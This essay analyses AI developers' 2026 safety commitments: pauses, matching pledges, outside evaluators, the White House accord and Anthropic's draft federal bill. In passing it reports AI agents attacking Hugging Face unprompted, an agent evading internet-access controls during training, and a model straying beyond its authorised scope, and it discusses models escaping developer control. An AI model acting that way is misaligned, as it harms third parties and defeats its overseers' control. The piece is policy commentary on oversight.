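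Under the conditions it set itself, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's pledge allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, provided they remain stronger than the competitor's. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a careless rival at three, OpenAI could drop to four and still be the more careful of the two. The only other limit would be its own assessment of the overall risk.

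There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before, while still inconveniencing legitimate users. But every company can make this argument, and even if each is right that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk, the combined added risk may be large. The clause's best protection is the duty to announce an adjustment, since that would at least let outsiders object.

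### From conditional pauses to outside evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. In a short blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, Manton (2026) observed that a pause is convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would continue while its competitors stood still.

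*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September. Amodei had become worried that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also worried because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July without being instructed to.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, but did so without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI "will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges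 AI companies to slow model development*.

The promise to admit evaluators was therefore an unconditional limit, but on secrecy rather than training. Evaluators cannot stop a training run, though they can make it harder for a company to break its other promises unnoticed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Another evaluator, the biosecurity group SecureBio, began with less access and needs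 approval to publish.

These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. He wrote in *AI #197* in December that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he concludes that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

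President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the promise was made but before it was fulfilled. The companies' pledges included working with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that sees a rival back out can follow without breaking any law. In practice, this makes it resemble a matching pledge. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

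### Pauses and waiting periods

OpenAI's most visible acts of restraint in 2026 were ad hoc pauses. In August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around controls on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

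OpenAI probably gave something up by making these decisions, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as talk. But managers made them after the trouble had started and could also end them. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided when that condition was met. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

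Anthropic announced a pause of its own on 30 November, moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

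Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But the blog accepts that a delay took place, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors.

Anthropic also adopted a small rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. The limit is unconditional, though Anthropic calls it an experiment and exempts safety and security research. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

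In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates how much time the shorter wait would add. If AI were six generations from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should take the longer delay without waiting for anyone else.

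Amodei (2026) makes one more promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do. But it has no trigger that an outsider could check, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect Amodei to notice that he was wrong and then stop. The 2023 thresholds were more useful to an outside critic, even though they were ambiguous.

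### Asking for a law

A company that asks for a law has not yet limited itself. But if the law passes, the company loses the power it has under any voluntary policy to cancel the limit. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. In June, Amodei had asked for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder reports that he compared it to the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly.

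In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, admit outside evaluators and report serious incidents. These rules would also apply to Anthropic.

The draft also put tight limits on the government. Officials could block a model only if they could foresee a risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in losses, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it had to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

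Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that an order to stop training would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. The bill would also override state laws on safety plans, evaluation and incident reports. Wiblin thinks the bill was also meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model, but the leaked wording did not do this.

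The draft would therefore have bound regulators and state legislatures along with Anthropic and its large rivals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concludes that business interests had won out over safety concerns. Wiblin sees another possible motive for the limits on government. Parts of the Trump administration had been hostile to Anthropic, which might reasonably fear giving them broad discretion. But Wiblin points out that Anthropic could have guarded against this by letting state attorneys general go to the federal court too.

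Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules. He proposed letting the authorities block a model's training as well as its release when its capabilities exceeded its safeguards.

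These proposals would restrict Anthropic much more than the October draft would, but they are not yet a bill, and Congress has not passed a competing one. The leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding certain duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors announced on 19 November that more protective state laws would survive, but had not released the new text. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what they will do about AI.

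### Holding back rivals, or the only sensible pledge in a race

Seip could easily have explained this record. On his view, a company that is ahead asks for rules that keep the others behind. It offers to pause if everyone else does, knowing that someone will refuse, and it keeps the right to decide when its own limits apply.

A small model with invented payoffs shows why a sincere company might make the same offer. Two companies each decide whether to pause. Each gets 2 if both continue and 3 if both pause. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

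Suppose the first company promises to pause whatever happens. Its rival gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, so it continues, and the first company gets 0. Now suppose the first company promises to pause only if its rival does. The rival gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so both pause. The matching pledge gives both companies a better result than the unconditional one, but only if each can see whether the other has stopped and believes the other will respond. The need to see whether a rival has stopped is a good reason to start with outside evaluators.

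The conclusion also depends on giving stopping alone a value of zero. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI firm, defends something like this assumption. He argues that leading companies can take costly precautions only while they are ahead, and that if they paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. Häggström would put the value of stopping alone much higher, because one fewer company would be adding to the danger. If stopping alone is worth 2.5, a company whose rival refuses to pause does better to stop anyway.

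In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects to the assumption that the careful company should stay ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended this assumption against people who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Vitalik argues that any company can tell itself that it is the good one and must build dangerous AI first, and that its plan will then be the same in practice as that of a company that simply wants to win.

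Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course between the two pledges. A company would stop work on new capabilities first, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed, so it would risk a limited loss instead of its whole position. Irving also doubts that a matching pledge is easier to obtain than a pause, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing.

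The two readings lead to different predictions about who will bear the burden. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that trained four such models in a year would wait 240 to 360 days in total, while a follower that trained one would wait 60 to 90. The rule would probably burden the leader most, which is hard to explain if the leader only wants to hold others back. But large companies can more easily absorb fixed costs such as audits. Anthropic has supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

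The timing of Amodei's arguments also counts in his favour. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* points out that he made them when OpenAI was clearly ahead, kept making them as Anthropic caught up, and still makes them now that Anthropic leads. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and so probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches quotes this claim but notes that he made it months afterwards. The later delay to pretraining is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because Anthropic kept releasing products. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

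The other test is who can cancel a pledge.

| Pledge | Kind | Who can cancel or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Unconditional limit, with a warning that it might change | Anthropic, which did so in 2026 |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Matching pledge | OpenAI, if it judges that its conditions hold |
| Access for outside evaluators | Unconditional limit | The company that grants it |
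| White House accord | Voluntary joint promise, close to a matching pledge | Each company, for itself |
| OpenAI's halted training and shelved release | Ad hoc pause | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Ad hoc pause | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Unconditional limit | Anthropic |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Call for law | Congress, if it passes such a law |

A company that sincerely wants to limit itself has a reason to move its promises into the last row, while one that only wants the credit has a reason not to. By this test, Amodei's public request for a law that could stop Anthropic's own training counts as evidence that the company sincerely wants to limit itself. The draft that Anthropic circulated privately counts as evidence against this, because the draft would have made an order to stop training very hard to obtain.

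The revised bill will be better evidence than either. If Anthropic supports a version that lets states or a federal agency halt the company's training without first proving that a catastrophe is imminent, it will have asked for a limit that it cannot lift. Anthropic could also adopt the 60-day wait for a fixed trial period before any law requires it, and let METR report whether it complied. It would lose part of its lead by doing so, and its rivals would be free to keep going.
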